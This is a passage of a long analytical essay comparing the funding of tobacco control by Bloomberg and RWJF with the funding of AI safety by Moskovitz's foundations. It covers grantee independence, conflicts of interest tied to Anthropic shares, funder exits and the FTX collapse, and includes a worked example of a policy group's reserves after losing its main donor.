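| September 2019 | Bloomberg and Myers announce the $160 million campaign |
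| By March 2021 | The American Cancer Society has dropped its advice that switching is better than smoking |
| February 2023 | Bloomberg Philanthropies pledges another $140 million for work against teenage vaping in the United States |

The government issued its warning a year before the campaign, so the charities had a reason to change their minds that was unrelated to any grant. Altria's purchase gave them another, because the movement's oldest opponent now owned a large part of the most popular e-cigarette company.

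Laura Makaroff, a senior vice president at the American Cancer Society, said the society changed its position because vaping had grown and the FDA had failed to regulate e-cigarettes. The growth in vaping explains the call for a flavour ban better than it explains the new advice to smokers. If many teenagers are vaping, a charity has good reason to want sweet flavours banned, but teenage vaping doesn't make cigarettes any less dangerous to a 55-year-old smoker. The FDA's inaction is a better reason for the new advice. A charity might well hesitate to recommend products that no regulator had checked, especially in 2019, when there were alarming, unexplained deaths linked to vaping. Even so, the society could have said only that it couldn't vouch for e-cigarettes, rather than telling smokers not to use them.

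The Truth Initiative is the closest thing to a control group in this case. Its money came from the tobacco settlement, so it could have broken with Bloomberg without risking its survival. It had also once embraced harm reduction, yet it took a harder line than the charities he funded. It now wants to end nicotine addiction, which would mean removing every e-cigarette from the market. Robin Koval, then its chief executive, said that it was following the science. The other charities might well have changed position without Bloomberg's grants too.

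This is only one comparison, and other factors complicate it. Truth's founding president, Cheryl Healton, and the head of its research institute, David Abrams, both favour harm reduction, and they had left. Truth also belonged to a coalition with Bloomberg's grantees, so he could have influenced it without funding it.

There is other evidence that the charities believed what they were saying. The American Heart Association gave $612,000 to the San Francisco ballot campaigns, about 5 percent of what they raised. A charity that only wanted to protect a grant could have lent its name and kept its cash. (On the other hand, a charity with a generous donor has more of its own money free for such things.)

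Most of the prominent dissenters had left posts where losing a Bloomberg grant could have hurt them, which gives more reason to suspect that money mattered. Steven Schroeder, RWJF's former president, called San Francisco's policy "dubious public health" because shops there can sell cigarettes and marijuana but not e-cigarettes. Tom Miller, a former chairman of the Truth Initiative, thinks e-cigarettes could save millions of lives. Cliff Douglas, another dissenter, used to be the American Cancer Society's vice president for tobacco control.

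The fact that many of the dissenters were former officials is weak evidence that grantees cannot disagree with their funder. A scientific society has one president at a time but may have dozens of living former presidents, so a long list of its most eminent members will consist mostly of former officials. Current staff at any charity also rarely contradict its official position in public, whoever funds it. Some of the dissenters did have current jobs. Abrams was a professor at New York University, and Michael Cummings, who said that Bloomberg appeared blind to the emerging science, was a professor at the Medical University of South Carolina.

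Neither of the two long investigations in The Chronicle of Philanthropy names a charity that took Bloomberg's money, publicly recommended switching and kept its grant. Such a case would be much better evidence of independence. When the magazine asked the American Cancer Society, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the Truth Initiative about the dispute in 2023, all three declined to comment.

An organisation that wanted to argue for e-cigarettes would also have struggled to pay its staff. In 2021 virtually all the philanthropic money in the debate went to opponents of vaping. Most of it came from Bloomberg and some from the foundation of CVS, a drugstore chain. Ethan Nadelmann, who founded the Drug Policy Alliance, said that harm reduction had essentially no philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, had considered supporting tobacco control, including harm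 reduction, so it might have become another source of money in Bloomberg's field.

Philip Morris International, a cigarette company, gave large sums to harm reduction. In 2017 it created the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and promised it $80 million a year for 12 years. Anti-smoking groups said the foundation could not be independent of its only funder, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy concluded that they were right. The company halved its payments in 2020, and the foundation's president left the next year. Douglas took over in October 2023, after the board agreed to break with Philip Morris. The foundation still accepted a final payment of $122.5 million, and Yolonda Richardson, by then the head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, said the money tainted it.

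A supporter of harm reduction could therefore go without funding or take it from a cigarette company, and taking the company's money gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss the argument. This favoured Bloomberg's side even if he never pressured any grantee.

He also showed little interest in hearing the other side. In about 2021 Schroeder, Healton, Warner, Douglas and Cummings, who had decades of experience in tobacco control, asked to discuss their concerns with him in private. He was under no obligation to meet them, and he declined.

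The rise in teenage vaping probably turned the charities against e-cigarettes, and Bloomberg's money then made it harder for them to change their position. In December 2023 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids was still describing a youth epidemic, although teenage vaping had fallen by more than 60 percent. Its main funder had pledged another $140 million that year to fight youth vaping. But the Truth Initiative also remained firmly opposed to e-cigarettes, so conviction may explain the charities' position as much as money does.

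Much of the public evidence comes from the magazine's two investigations, both written by Gunther. He says openly that he thinks San Francisco's ban makes no sense as public health policy. Anyone can check the charities' positions, but he chose which dissenters to quote.

### Dissent among AI safety grantees

AI safety groups are harder to test in this way, because few of them give the public simple advice that an outsider could compare before and after a grant. Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff wrote that it was normal for grantees to disagree with them, even substantially. They said they had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of their work, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Grantees often argued for different and sometimes nearly opposite policies and, in the staff's opinion, criticised AI companies too rarely.

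This kind of disagreement is fairly easy to tolerate, because a funder that pays for research should want to know if its assumptions are wrong. Continuing to pay someone who embarrasses the donor is harder, and on this point the funder's critics distinguish between the staff and Moskovitz.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the AI safety community, makes this criticism in Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode with accompanying notes. He claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obviously low, because the staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

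If this is right, the funding process can be stricter than the donor himself. A grantmaker who can't count on a conversation with Moskovitz will drop an odd-looking project, even one Moskovitz would have been happy to fund once someone explained it.

The podcast's own notes describe the episode as one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one. In an online discussion, Moskovitz objected that other people had framed the whole debate as one about reputation, while he cares about where he believes his responsibility lies. He said that he wanted agency over his grants, that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders, and that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

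The two men disagree more about Moskovitz's motives than about whether his preferences matter. For a grantee, the donor's motive matters less than knowing what he will refuse to fund. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation had decided to stop funding some sub-causes that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants. Habryka complained that the announcement didn't make clear which groups had become ineligible.

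Habryka listed Redwood Research among the organisations he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, though he said he was quite uncertain about it. Redwood has since received a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to TNW. Either Habryka misjudged the funder or its preferences changed.

Habryka's position resembles that of the retired tobacco officials. He said that Lightcone couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money, so he had no grant to lose by criticising the funder, although losing access to funding can also give a person a grievance. The break may not be complete, because Moskovitz has donated to Lightcone Commons, which, judging by its name, is connected with Lightcone.

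Habryka accepts that Open Philanthropy's staff are willing to work with their critics. But he guesses that Good Ventures is much less willing, and that publicly criticising Moskovitz could affect whether a grant goes through. A grantee that had criticised Moskovitz publicly and kept its funding would be good evidence against this guess. Redwood's grant doesn't settle the question, because a group can be unconventional without having criticised the donor.

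Reports of self-censorship are mostly second-hand. One participant in an online debate had heard a few people say that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate AI safety policies in public, because they feared the effect on Anthropic. Another said the funder had tried to restrain people who wanted to explain the dangers of AI bluntly to policymakers, often because it thought them too inexperienced, but that this had become less severe. Neither named a case that others could check, and a funder could have good reason to discourage an inexperienced lobbyist.

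The lack of documented cases doesn't tell us much, because a person who decides not to publish something usually leaves no record of it. An anonymous survey could ask grantees whether they had dropped or softened a public statement in the past year because of what a funder might think, and ask the same question of groups with several funders of similar size. If the first group said yes much more often, that would be better evidence than anything now available from either field.

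Transformer, a publication about AI, is easier to assess because its work is public. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder. Under Transformer's rules, funders may not choose or review stories, and articles about a funder must disclose the relationship.

Transformer has criticised people close to its funder, Coefficient. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the Public First Action network for keeping some donors anonymous. Coefficient has no listed grant to that network, and Anthropic was the only disclosed donor to the network's central nonprofit at the time. The article is therefore good evidence that Transformer will criticise AI safety groups, but weaker evidence that it will criticise Coefficient.

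Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* deals more directly with the publication's main funder, Coefficient. It discusses Coefficient's connections with Anthropic and discloses the funding in the same paragraph. It also reports that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The editors were willing to print a serious accusation against their largest source of money, though investigating whether it was true would have been a harder test of their independence. Readers also can't learn from a disclosure which stories the reporters never proposed.

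### The funders' ties to industry

Elmore's accusation is about the donor's interests, which can matter even if every grantee feels free to speak. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, when it was a new company founded by people who had left OpenAI. He also served as a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

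The estimate of $500 million for the stake in November 2025 is now far out of date. Forbes later put the donated holding at up to 0.8 percent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as reported in WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The most the stake could have been worth on that basis is:

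0.8% × $1.5 trillion = $12 billion

The real figure could be much lower, because 0.8 percent is an upper limit and the couple's share would have shrunk as Anthropic issued new stock. But the New York Times also expected the investment to be worth billions.

Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return could go back into philanthropy. Moskovitz says they get no personal benefit from it. If so, neither can get richer by protecting Anthropic from regulation, which removes the most obvious motive for corruption.

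The foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rose. If the stake were worth $12 billion, a 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce its value by $1.2 billion, more than the $1 billion Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Giving the stake to charity therefore spreads the donor's financial interest in Anthropic, in a much weaker form, to the many groups that hope to receive some of the money. That interest would last at least until the couple sold the shares.

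This could make a funder reluctant to support a halt to advanced AI, which would greatly reduce the value of AI companies. It is unlikely to bias grants for training courses or most technical research. The risk is somewhere in between for evaluators and journalists, who may have to say something damaging about Anthropic in particular.

PauseAI's lack of a grant has other plausible explanations. Open Philanthropy listed few grants for lobbying, and its staff may have thought that protests were a poor tactic. Moskovitz has said publicly that he fears Anthropic and the rest of the industry are moving too fast for society to control. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said of AI companies in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Such statements are easy to make, but Open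 Philanthropy's policy staff also said that groups they directed money to regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass made a broader accusation in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that money from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares supported both the publisher of Transformer and METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and that this explained METR's favourable reviews. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. Berger replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for testing. Habryka has said that METR mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money too, to limit conflicts of interest.

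Even if money from the shares did reach METR, that would not show that METR had changed a finding. To show that, one would have to compare its reviews of Anthropic with its reviews of other companies, or with another evaluator's reviews of the same models. Bass is still right to ask where an evaluator's money comes from, since an evaluator is useful only if people believe both its good news and its bad news.

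Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reports that he led the development of the safety policy Anthropic published in February 2026, and that he favours measures companies can take to reduce risk without slowing down.

Karnofsky doesn't approve Coefficient's grants in his present job, so his marriage cannot directly affect who gets money today. It could have affected decisions while he was at Open Philanthropy and his wife was at Anthropic. His influence may also have outlasted his time there, because a founder hires people and helps shape which ideas seem reasonable. Former colleagues might find it awkward to fund a campaign against a friend's employer. None of this shows that his views on AI companies come from his marriage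 or his job. He may have gone to Anthropic because he already held them.

RWJF also had a tie to industry. Johnson & Johnson, whose stock endowed the foundation, has sold nicotine-replacement products, which help smokers quit. A suspicious observer could point out that the foundation spent $86 million on treatment for smokers and told its state coalitions to seek insurance coverage for people who wanted to quit. Both would tend to increase sales of these products.

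But only about 12 percent of RWJF's $700 million went to treatment. Most of the rest went to work such as research and campaigns for taxes and smoke-free laws, which there were good public health reasons to support. Those policies also lead more people to try to quit, so they might have increased sales of nicotine patches somewhat. The suspicion is hard to test because almost anything that reduces smoking could help a company that sells quitting aids.

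E-cigarettes would be a better test, because they compete with patches and gum. A foundation that wanted to protect Johnson & Johnson would have reason to oppose them. But RWJF decided to wind down its tobacco programmes in 2003, long before Juul. Schroeder, who had led its campaign, became one of the best-known supporters of vaping as a way to quit, which is hard to explain as loyalty to a company that sold a rival product.

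Johnson & Johnson also had many other products and did not make cigarettes, so the tobacco control movement's success could hardly hurt it. Anthropic makes the technology that AI safety groups want to restrain. Some rules might help Anthropic if smaller rivals found them harder to meet, but a halt to advanced AI would cost its shareholders a lot of money. One of those shareholders is the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake.

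## What happens when the funder changes course or new donors arrive

A dominant funder can leave for reasons unrelated to how well its grantees are doing. A foundation may appoint a new president, or a donor may lose a fortune or take up another cause. RWJF's exit from tobacco control is the best case to study because it began more than twenty years ago and good figures on smoking exist for the years that followed.

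### How RWJF left tobacco

Risa Lavizzo-Mourey decided in 2003, soon after becoming president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF), to wind down its tobacco programmes and concentrate on obesity. SmokeLess States, which had funded the state coalitions, ended in June 2004. That October RWJF announced a final grant to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The grant ran until 2007. Lavizzo-Mourey's message in the foundation's annual report was titled *We Will Reverse the Epidemic of Childhood Obesity* (Lavizzo-Mourey, 2007).

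RWJF's last grant gave the Campaign some time to adjust. It was $14 million over three years, or about $4.7 million a year, whereas RWJF had been paying about $10 million of the Campaign's $15 million annual budget. William Corr, the executive director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2005 that his new fundraising drive had nothing to do with RWJF's shifting priorities and that he didn't expect any foundation to support the Campaign for ever. He may have said this out of tact, since RWJF had just cut its support by more than half and the Campaign needed to raise money.

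The state coalitions lost more. RWJF followed SmokeLess States with Tobacco Policy Change, which supported organisations in 33 states from June 2004 to December 2010, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2012). It cost about $12 million, or $1.8 million a year, while SmokeLess States had cost at least $8 million a year. RWJF also wanted new partners from groups that tobacco laws had been slow to help, such as poor communities and tribal nations, so a coalition of cancer and heart charities that had relied on SmokeLess States money could not assume that it would qualify.

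According to Open Philanthropy's draft history, evaluators hired by RWJF concluded that its grassroots coalitions tended to fade away after their funding ended. The history gives no count of closures. Research on similar groups suggests the decline may have been gradual. *Reframing Substance Misuse Prevention* reports that 10 percent of a set of Pennsylvania coalitions against drug and alcohol misuse closed as soon as their funding ended, and a third had closed within four years. Another study found that most such coalitions stayed active for a while, but many lost income and paid staff. *Developing an evidence-based program sustainability training curriculum* cites an estimate that up to 40 percent of health programmes end within two years of losing their funding. The comparison is loose because these groups mostly ran services rather than campaigns for laws.

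Some of the surviving coalitions took up other issues. In the last round of Tobacco Policy Change, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation asked its grantees to apply their skills to a second health problem. The Houston coalition, which had won the city's first smoke-free ordinance, went on to promote exercise in an underused park. A coalition in Kentucky took up radon, a radioactive gas that collects in buildings, and struggled because there was no national network to help it. Marjorie Paloma, a senior policy adviser, told the foundation that these projects showed advocacy skills could transfer to other issues.

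They probably do show that, but the distortion view also predicts that groups will adapt to whatever their funder wants next, and the Houston coalition moved from smoking to exercise while RWJF was moving from smoking to obesity. Paloma said the foundation wanted to give communities flexibility, and a group in New Orleans used it to press for grocery stores and rules on alcohol sales as well as tobacco. It is hard to know how many of these groups would have chosen a second issue if RWJF hadn't asked for one.

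### Why smoking stopped falling

Adult smoking in the United States had been falling for decades, but the rate was 20.9 percent in 2005 and still 20.6 percent in 2009. The stall started around 2004, the year SmokeLess States ended, but most of the evidence points to causes other than RWJF's exit.

The loss of coalitions is unlikely to be the main reason smoking stopped falling, partly because the two happened too close together. A coalition reduces smoking by helping to pass laws, which may take years, so losing one should affect smoking only after a delay. Smoke-free laws were also still spreading when smoking stopped falling. State and local smoking bans in bars covered 54 percent of Americans in 2009 and 62.8 percent by July 2010.

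State governments were also cutting far larger sums than RWJF had ever spent. According to RWJF's *A Decade of Broken Promises* (2008), states took in $203.5 billion from tobacco taxes and settlements in ten years and spent about 3 percent of it, $6.5 billion, on preventing smoking and helping people quit. A 6 percent cut in this spending, which averaged $650 million a year, would have equaled RWJF's average annual tobacco budget of a little under $40 million.

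Many states made deep cuts to their anti-smoking programs in the early 2000s and again after the financial crisis, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Anti-Smoking Programs Are Slashed* (2010). Steven Schroeder, who had led RWJF's campaign, wrote in January 2004 that many experts already wished the states had been more committed to tobacco control when they settled, as *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004) reported.

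The American Legacy Foundation was shrinking too. It received its last settlement payment in 2003 and was cutting its $160 million budget by $10 million to $20 million a year. Each annual cut was larger than the average yearly cost of SmokeLess States.

Meanwhile, cigarette companies were discounting heavily to offset higher taxes and spending more on marketing, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *CDC Survey Finds Adult Smoking Declines Have Stalled*. Tom Frieden, then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), blamed the industry and governments that had failed to do what they knew would work (Hartman, 2010, *Smoking Rate Has Stopped Declining, Says CDC*). The Campaign and Frieden both wanted governments to spend more, so they had reason to stress this explanation, but the sums involved support it.

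The renewed decline in smoking is further evidence against blaming RWJF for the stall. Smoking fell to 19.3 percent in 2010, according to the CDC's *Vital Signs* (2011), and to 19 percent in 2011. RWJF did not make another large grant to the Campaign until 2013. If RWJF's absence had caused the stall, smoking should not have started falling again before it returned.

RWJF's exit may still have done some indirect damage. Sparks notes in *Advocacy as a Tobacco Control Strategy* that SmokeLess States was the only national programme to fund coalitions led from outside state health departments. A health department can hardly campaign publicly against its own governor's budget. Federal money was no substitute, because the tobacco industry had persuaded Congress in 1994 to stop recipients from using it to lobby state and local governments. So the coalitions best placed to object were losing their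 main foundation grant just as states were cutting their tobacco control programmes.

This is plausible, but the available studies can't show how much it mattered. Chaloupka (2009) reported that fewer young people smoked in states where tobacco control programmes had more money, but his figures pooled state, federal and RWJF funds. The finding suggests that total funding matters, but it doesn't show whether a dollar for an independent coalition does more than a dollar for a health department.

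### What lasted, and who paid next

Smoking bans lasted best because, once a ban is in force, nobody has to pay for it again and opponents have to campaign to repeal it. RWJF's work on treatment also had a lasting result. In 1996 the standard report card for American health plans added a measure of whether doctors had advised smokers to quit, and insurers kept collecting the answers.

Tobacco taxes are less durable because most states set them in cents per pack. With inflation at 3 percent, a fixed tax loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Maintaining its real value requires another campaign, which is difficult if the coalition that won the first one no longer exists.

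The largest victory came in 2009, after RWJF had stopped funding the Campaign, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. The Campaign was a prominent adviser on the bill. RWJF had supported it through most of the decade it spent on this, but the Campaign could not have finished that work if it had closed in 2007. Adult smoking later fell to 11.5 percent in 2021, according to *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*, which names the 2009 law as a key measure.

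The Campaign survived partly because it found another very rich donor. Michael Bloomberg made his first large pledge to tobacco control in August 2006, while RWJF's last grant was still running, and the Campaign became one of the main partners in his global programme. There is no public sign that the two funders planned this timing.

Bloomberg replaced RWJF as the Campaign's main funder, but his early pledges were for poorer countries. They gave the Campaign's Washington office work abroad and did not replace the money RWJF had given to state coalitions in the United States. His first large US programme, in 2019, was about teenage vaping.

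RWJF partly reversed its decision after ten years, a long time for a small coalition to wait. In April 2013 it gave the Campaign $8 million for a three-year effort on taxes, smoke-free laws and help with quitting, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2013). The American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association added $1 million each. Lavizzo-Mourey, who had ended the original programmes, said smoking rates were "still unacceptably high".

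### Good Ventures' exits and the FTX collapse

The main funder of AI safety has narrowed what it funds but has not left the field. Good Ventures dropped some sub-causes in 2024. Moskovitz and his critic Oliver Habryka disagree about why, but those sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of the foundation's yearly grants.

Moskovitz and Tuna gave away just over $600 million in fiscal 2025, and 5 percent of that would be about $30 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an obvious place for a rejected AI safety group to apply, gave $35 million to all its grantees in 2025, so it could not have replaced that much funding. The AI part of the loss was smaller, though, because the exits also covered other causes.

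An affected group could lose most of its income through a decision that barely changed the foundation's total giving. When Good Ventures would not fund a proposal, the funder's staff sometimes took it to other donors. That was better than no help, but it meant the same few people ran the search for replacement funding.

The FTX collapse was much worse for the groups it hit. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed a philanthropic programme called the Future Fund. When the exchange failed in November 2022, groups that had counted on promised grants never received them. According to Transformer, the bankruptcy also forced some groups to return money they already had. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees. This was generous and sensible, but it probably left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

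The Campaign had four years between Lavizzo-Mourey's decision and the end of its last RWJF grant. The Future Fund's grantees had no notice, and a clawback can include money that a group has already spent on salaries.

### How much new money is coming

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charitable purposes, and its seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their stakes, according to a story by Pollard (2026) of the Associated Press. At the listing price the company's pledge is worth $75 billion. Forbes estimated early in 2026 that each founder held about 1.8 percent, which gives:

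7 × 1.8% × 80% × $1.5 trillion ≈ $151 billion

The true figure is probably lower, because issuing new shares reduces existing owners' percentages. In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the same calculation gave about $38 billion. The value of the founders' promise had roughly quadrupled in nine months, though none of them had promised more.

Employees have pledged money too. Anthropic offered early staff a 3:1 match on donations, so an employee who gave $1 million of shares could direct $4 million to charity. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half the company's employees take part in donation matching.

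The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and appoints its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion. This implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion, well below what investors were paying in 2026. The foundation plans to give at least $1 billion this year, and about $250 million of that may go to AI safety.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW. His estimate closely follows a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May she put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion and assumed a payout of 10 percent a year, or $37 billion. A JPMorgan adviser puts the figure at about $30 billion a year in Forbes Croatia's *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa*.

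The payout rate is the weakest part of the model. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $1 billion from a stake worth $130 billion, it pays out about 0.8 percent. If every holder gave at that rate, the total would be:

$370 billion × 0.8% ≈ $3 billion a year

At 5 percent, roughly the minimum for American private foundations, it would be $18.5 billion. Berger's figure therefore requires the new donors to give much faster than the largest of them has so far. They may speed up, because most of the wealth has only just become easy to sell. Still, $40 billion is best read as what could happen if nearly everything goes well.

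AI safety would need only a small part of the $40 billion. The eleven grantmakers counted earlier expect to give the field about $1.8 billion in 2026, which is 4.5 percent of that sum. But the field can't count on receiving that share, because wealthy AI employees have other interests. When Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient's programme on farm animals, appeared on a podcast popular in the AI industry, the host offered to match $250,000 in donations. The appeal raised nearly $2.5 million, and Bollard thinks most of the donors worked for AI companies. He has raised $40 million for farm animals this year.

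Anthropic has also said its 5 percent fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. It has suggested the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use. An advocacy group that wants to change legislation can expect little from the fund, however large it becomes, and will have to approach the founders or employees individually.

### More donors, but perhaps the same advisers

The new wealth should reduce Coefficient's share of AI safety money, which already looks likely to fall in 2026, but it may not reduce Coefficient's control over the agenda. Most new donors have jobs and no staff to assess grants. Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join one of its funds, and Transformer expects Coefficient to benefit from Anthropic money, along with other advisers such as Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation. If a thousand Anthropic employees follow Coefficient's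 recommendations, a group that Coefficient rejects will gain very little from the new money.

The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease prevention, and Berger says the two organisations compare notes. Such ties make a second funder less likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

Employees who give on their own may be more varied, and some might fund protest groups that every large funder has refused. One commenter quoted in Transformer instead expects donors inside the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, PauseAI and other groups hostile to the companies are unlikely to receive much. That is a reasonable guess about the average donor, but thousands of people hold these shares, and one or two exceptions could keep a small organisation alive.

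### When the money for scrutiny depends on AI shares

TNW points out that money to scrutinise AI companies increasingly comes from shares in those companies. If the shares fall, the budget for scrutiny falls too, and how bad this is depends on why the shares fell.

If investors lost interest in AI, grants would shrink, but the companies would also have less money to build powerful systems, so auditors might have less to do. A serious accident is more troubling because it could lower the price of AI companies' shares just when governments and the public most wanted an independent investigation. A group that won strict limits on AI development might also reduce its own donors' wealth.

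Tobacco control funding has had a similar flaw. California set aside 20 percent of a cigarette tax increase for its tobacco programme, so the programme lost income whenever someone quit smoking. That was tolerable because fewer smokers also meant less work. An AI accident, by contrast, would reduce funding for AI safety advocacy while giving advocates more work.

RWJF's endowment of Johnson & Johnson stock had no such connection with cigarettes. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune is in between, because its value depends partly on a company that builds AI. He and Tuna also put their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. The new donors are much more exposed, since many hold most of their wealth in the company they work for.

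New donors could affect a nonprofit's independence as well as the stability of its income. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviews. A reviewer hoping for those donations would have reason to care about Anthropic's share price even if it owned no shares. It could refuse gifts from Anthropic employees, as METR refuses money from AI companies, but that would be expensive if those employees became the field's largest donors.

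Donors can remove most of this risk by selling their AI shares, putting the proceeds into a broad investment fund and promising a grantee a fixed sum for several years. Many may not want to sell, because someone who believes that AI will transform the economy is likely to think the shares are still cheap, and holding them has been profitable so far.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a policy group spends $2 million a year and gets 70 percent of it, $1.4 million, from one donor. Its reserves of $1.5 million would cover nine months of spending. When the donor leaves, the group keeps its other income and raises $300,000 from new donors in the first year and $300,000 more in each year after that.

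The donor stops funding outright in one version and makes a two-year exit grant in the other, paying the full $1.4 million in the first year and $700,000 in the second.

| Year after the decision | Income lost | New income | Exit grant | Reserves at year's end, no exit grant | Reserves at year's end, with exit grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 million | $0.3 million | $1.4 million | $0.4 million | $1.8 million |
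| 2 | $1.4 million | $0.6 million | $0.7 million | Gone after six months | $1.7 million |
| 3 | $1.4 million | $0.9 million | None | – | $1.2 million |
| 4 | $1.4 million | $1.2 million | None | – | $1.0 million |
| 5 | $1.4 million | $1.5 million | None | – | $1.1 million |

Without the exit grant, the group runs out of money after eighteen months, although it would have been self-supporting by the fifth year. The grant is larger than necessary, and with it the group never comes close to closing. The shortfalls in the first four years total $2.6 million and the reserves cover $1.5 million, so a well-timed exit grant of $1.1 million, about nine months of the old support, would have been just enough.

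The group could also have survived by cutting its budget by 15 percent, or $300,000 a year, as soon as it heard the news. Its reserves would then have reached zero at the end of the third year, just before its income overtook its spending. But a director who doesn't know how fundraising will go may wait a year before laying anyone off, and by then a 15 percent cut would be too small.

If there are no new donors to find, the group closes after about 13 months without the exit grant and 31 months with it. The extra time is useful only when somebody else might fund the group, which is why losing a dominant funder is much more dangerous than losing a large one. If the donor had gone bankrupt, as FTX did, and its creditors had recovered the previous year's $1.4 million, the group would have $100,000 left, enough for about a month.

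### Ways to protect a grantee

Long grants are the simplest protection, but a grantee may neglect fundraising while they last, as the Campaign did during RWJF's five-year grant, and have to start when the support is already falling. A funder could avoid this by paying for fundraising from the start, or by reducing its share of the budget a little each year.

Endowments give more independence but cost far more. To produce $1.4 million a year at a 5 percent payout, the group in the example would need $28 million up front, equal to twenty years of its donor's grants. The approach has worked for the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative, which was still spending about $100 million a year in 2021 even though its settlement payments stopped in 2003. An endowment can also keep an organisation going long after it has stopped being useful, because nobody has to decide every few years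 whether it deserves more money.

Endowments make least sense to people who expect dangerous AI soon. An endowment that pays out 5 percent a year spends only about a quarter of its original value in five years, and people who think those years are decisive will want to spend the rest while it can still help. Those who expect the struggle to last as long as tobacco control has will worry more about having no money left in 2040.

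Members' dues are the hardest money for one rich person to take away. Groups can spend them on lobbying, and legislators may take a group with dues-paying members more seriously than one funded by a grant. But it is difficult to raise enough. To replace RWJF's $10 million a year, each of the 350,000 supporters the Campaign had found online would have had to pay about $29. If only one in twenty had paid, each would have had to give about $571. Dues can support a modest office and might let a group survive long enough to find another donor, but they are unlikely to pay for a large staff of researchers.

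Having several donors helps if they would not all leave together. RWJF required its coalitions to find matching money, partly to widen their support, but many faded anyway. One likely reason is that matching money is easiest to raise while there is a large grant to match. A charity that gives $50,000 to release $50,000 from RWJF may give less when its gift no longer brings in RWJF money.

AI safety groups now have a similar problem with donors who only appear to be independent of each other. A group supported by five Anthropic employees has some protection if one of them loses interest, but almost none if Anthropic's shares crash. If all five follow the same adviser's recommendations, one unfavourable assessment could lead them all to stop giving. A smaller grant from someone whose money came from property or shipping may be worth more to the group than a sixth gift from the AI industry.

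## Accusations that the movements are astroturf

People who call a movement astroturf may mean that it hides who funds it, that its supporters aren't real, or that its donors have persuaded the public to fear something it otherwise wouldn't. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an anonymous donor may fund an organisation with 100,000 sincere members.

Grant records and disclosure dates can show whether a group hid its funding. Checking whether its supporters are real means finding out who founded it, who comes to its meetings and whether anyone paid them for their opinions. Testing whether donors manufactured public opinion requires polls with the same question before and after the money arrived, and even those can't easily show why people changed their minds.

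### The Philippine regulator's grant

In December 2016 the Philippine Food and Drug Administration signed a grant agreement with Vital Strategies, one of Bloomberg's main partners. The grant was worth up to $150,430, and the Philippine government was to add about $336,000. The International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease (The Union) managed the grant. The project ran from February 2017 to June 2020, according to a draft committee report of the Philippine House of Representatives (2021).

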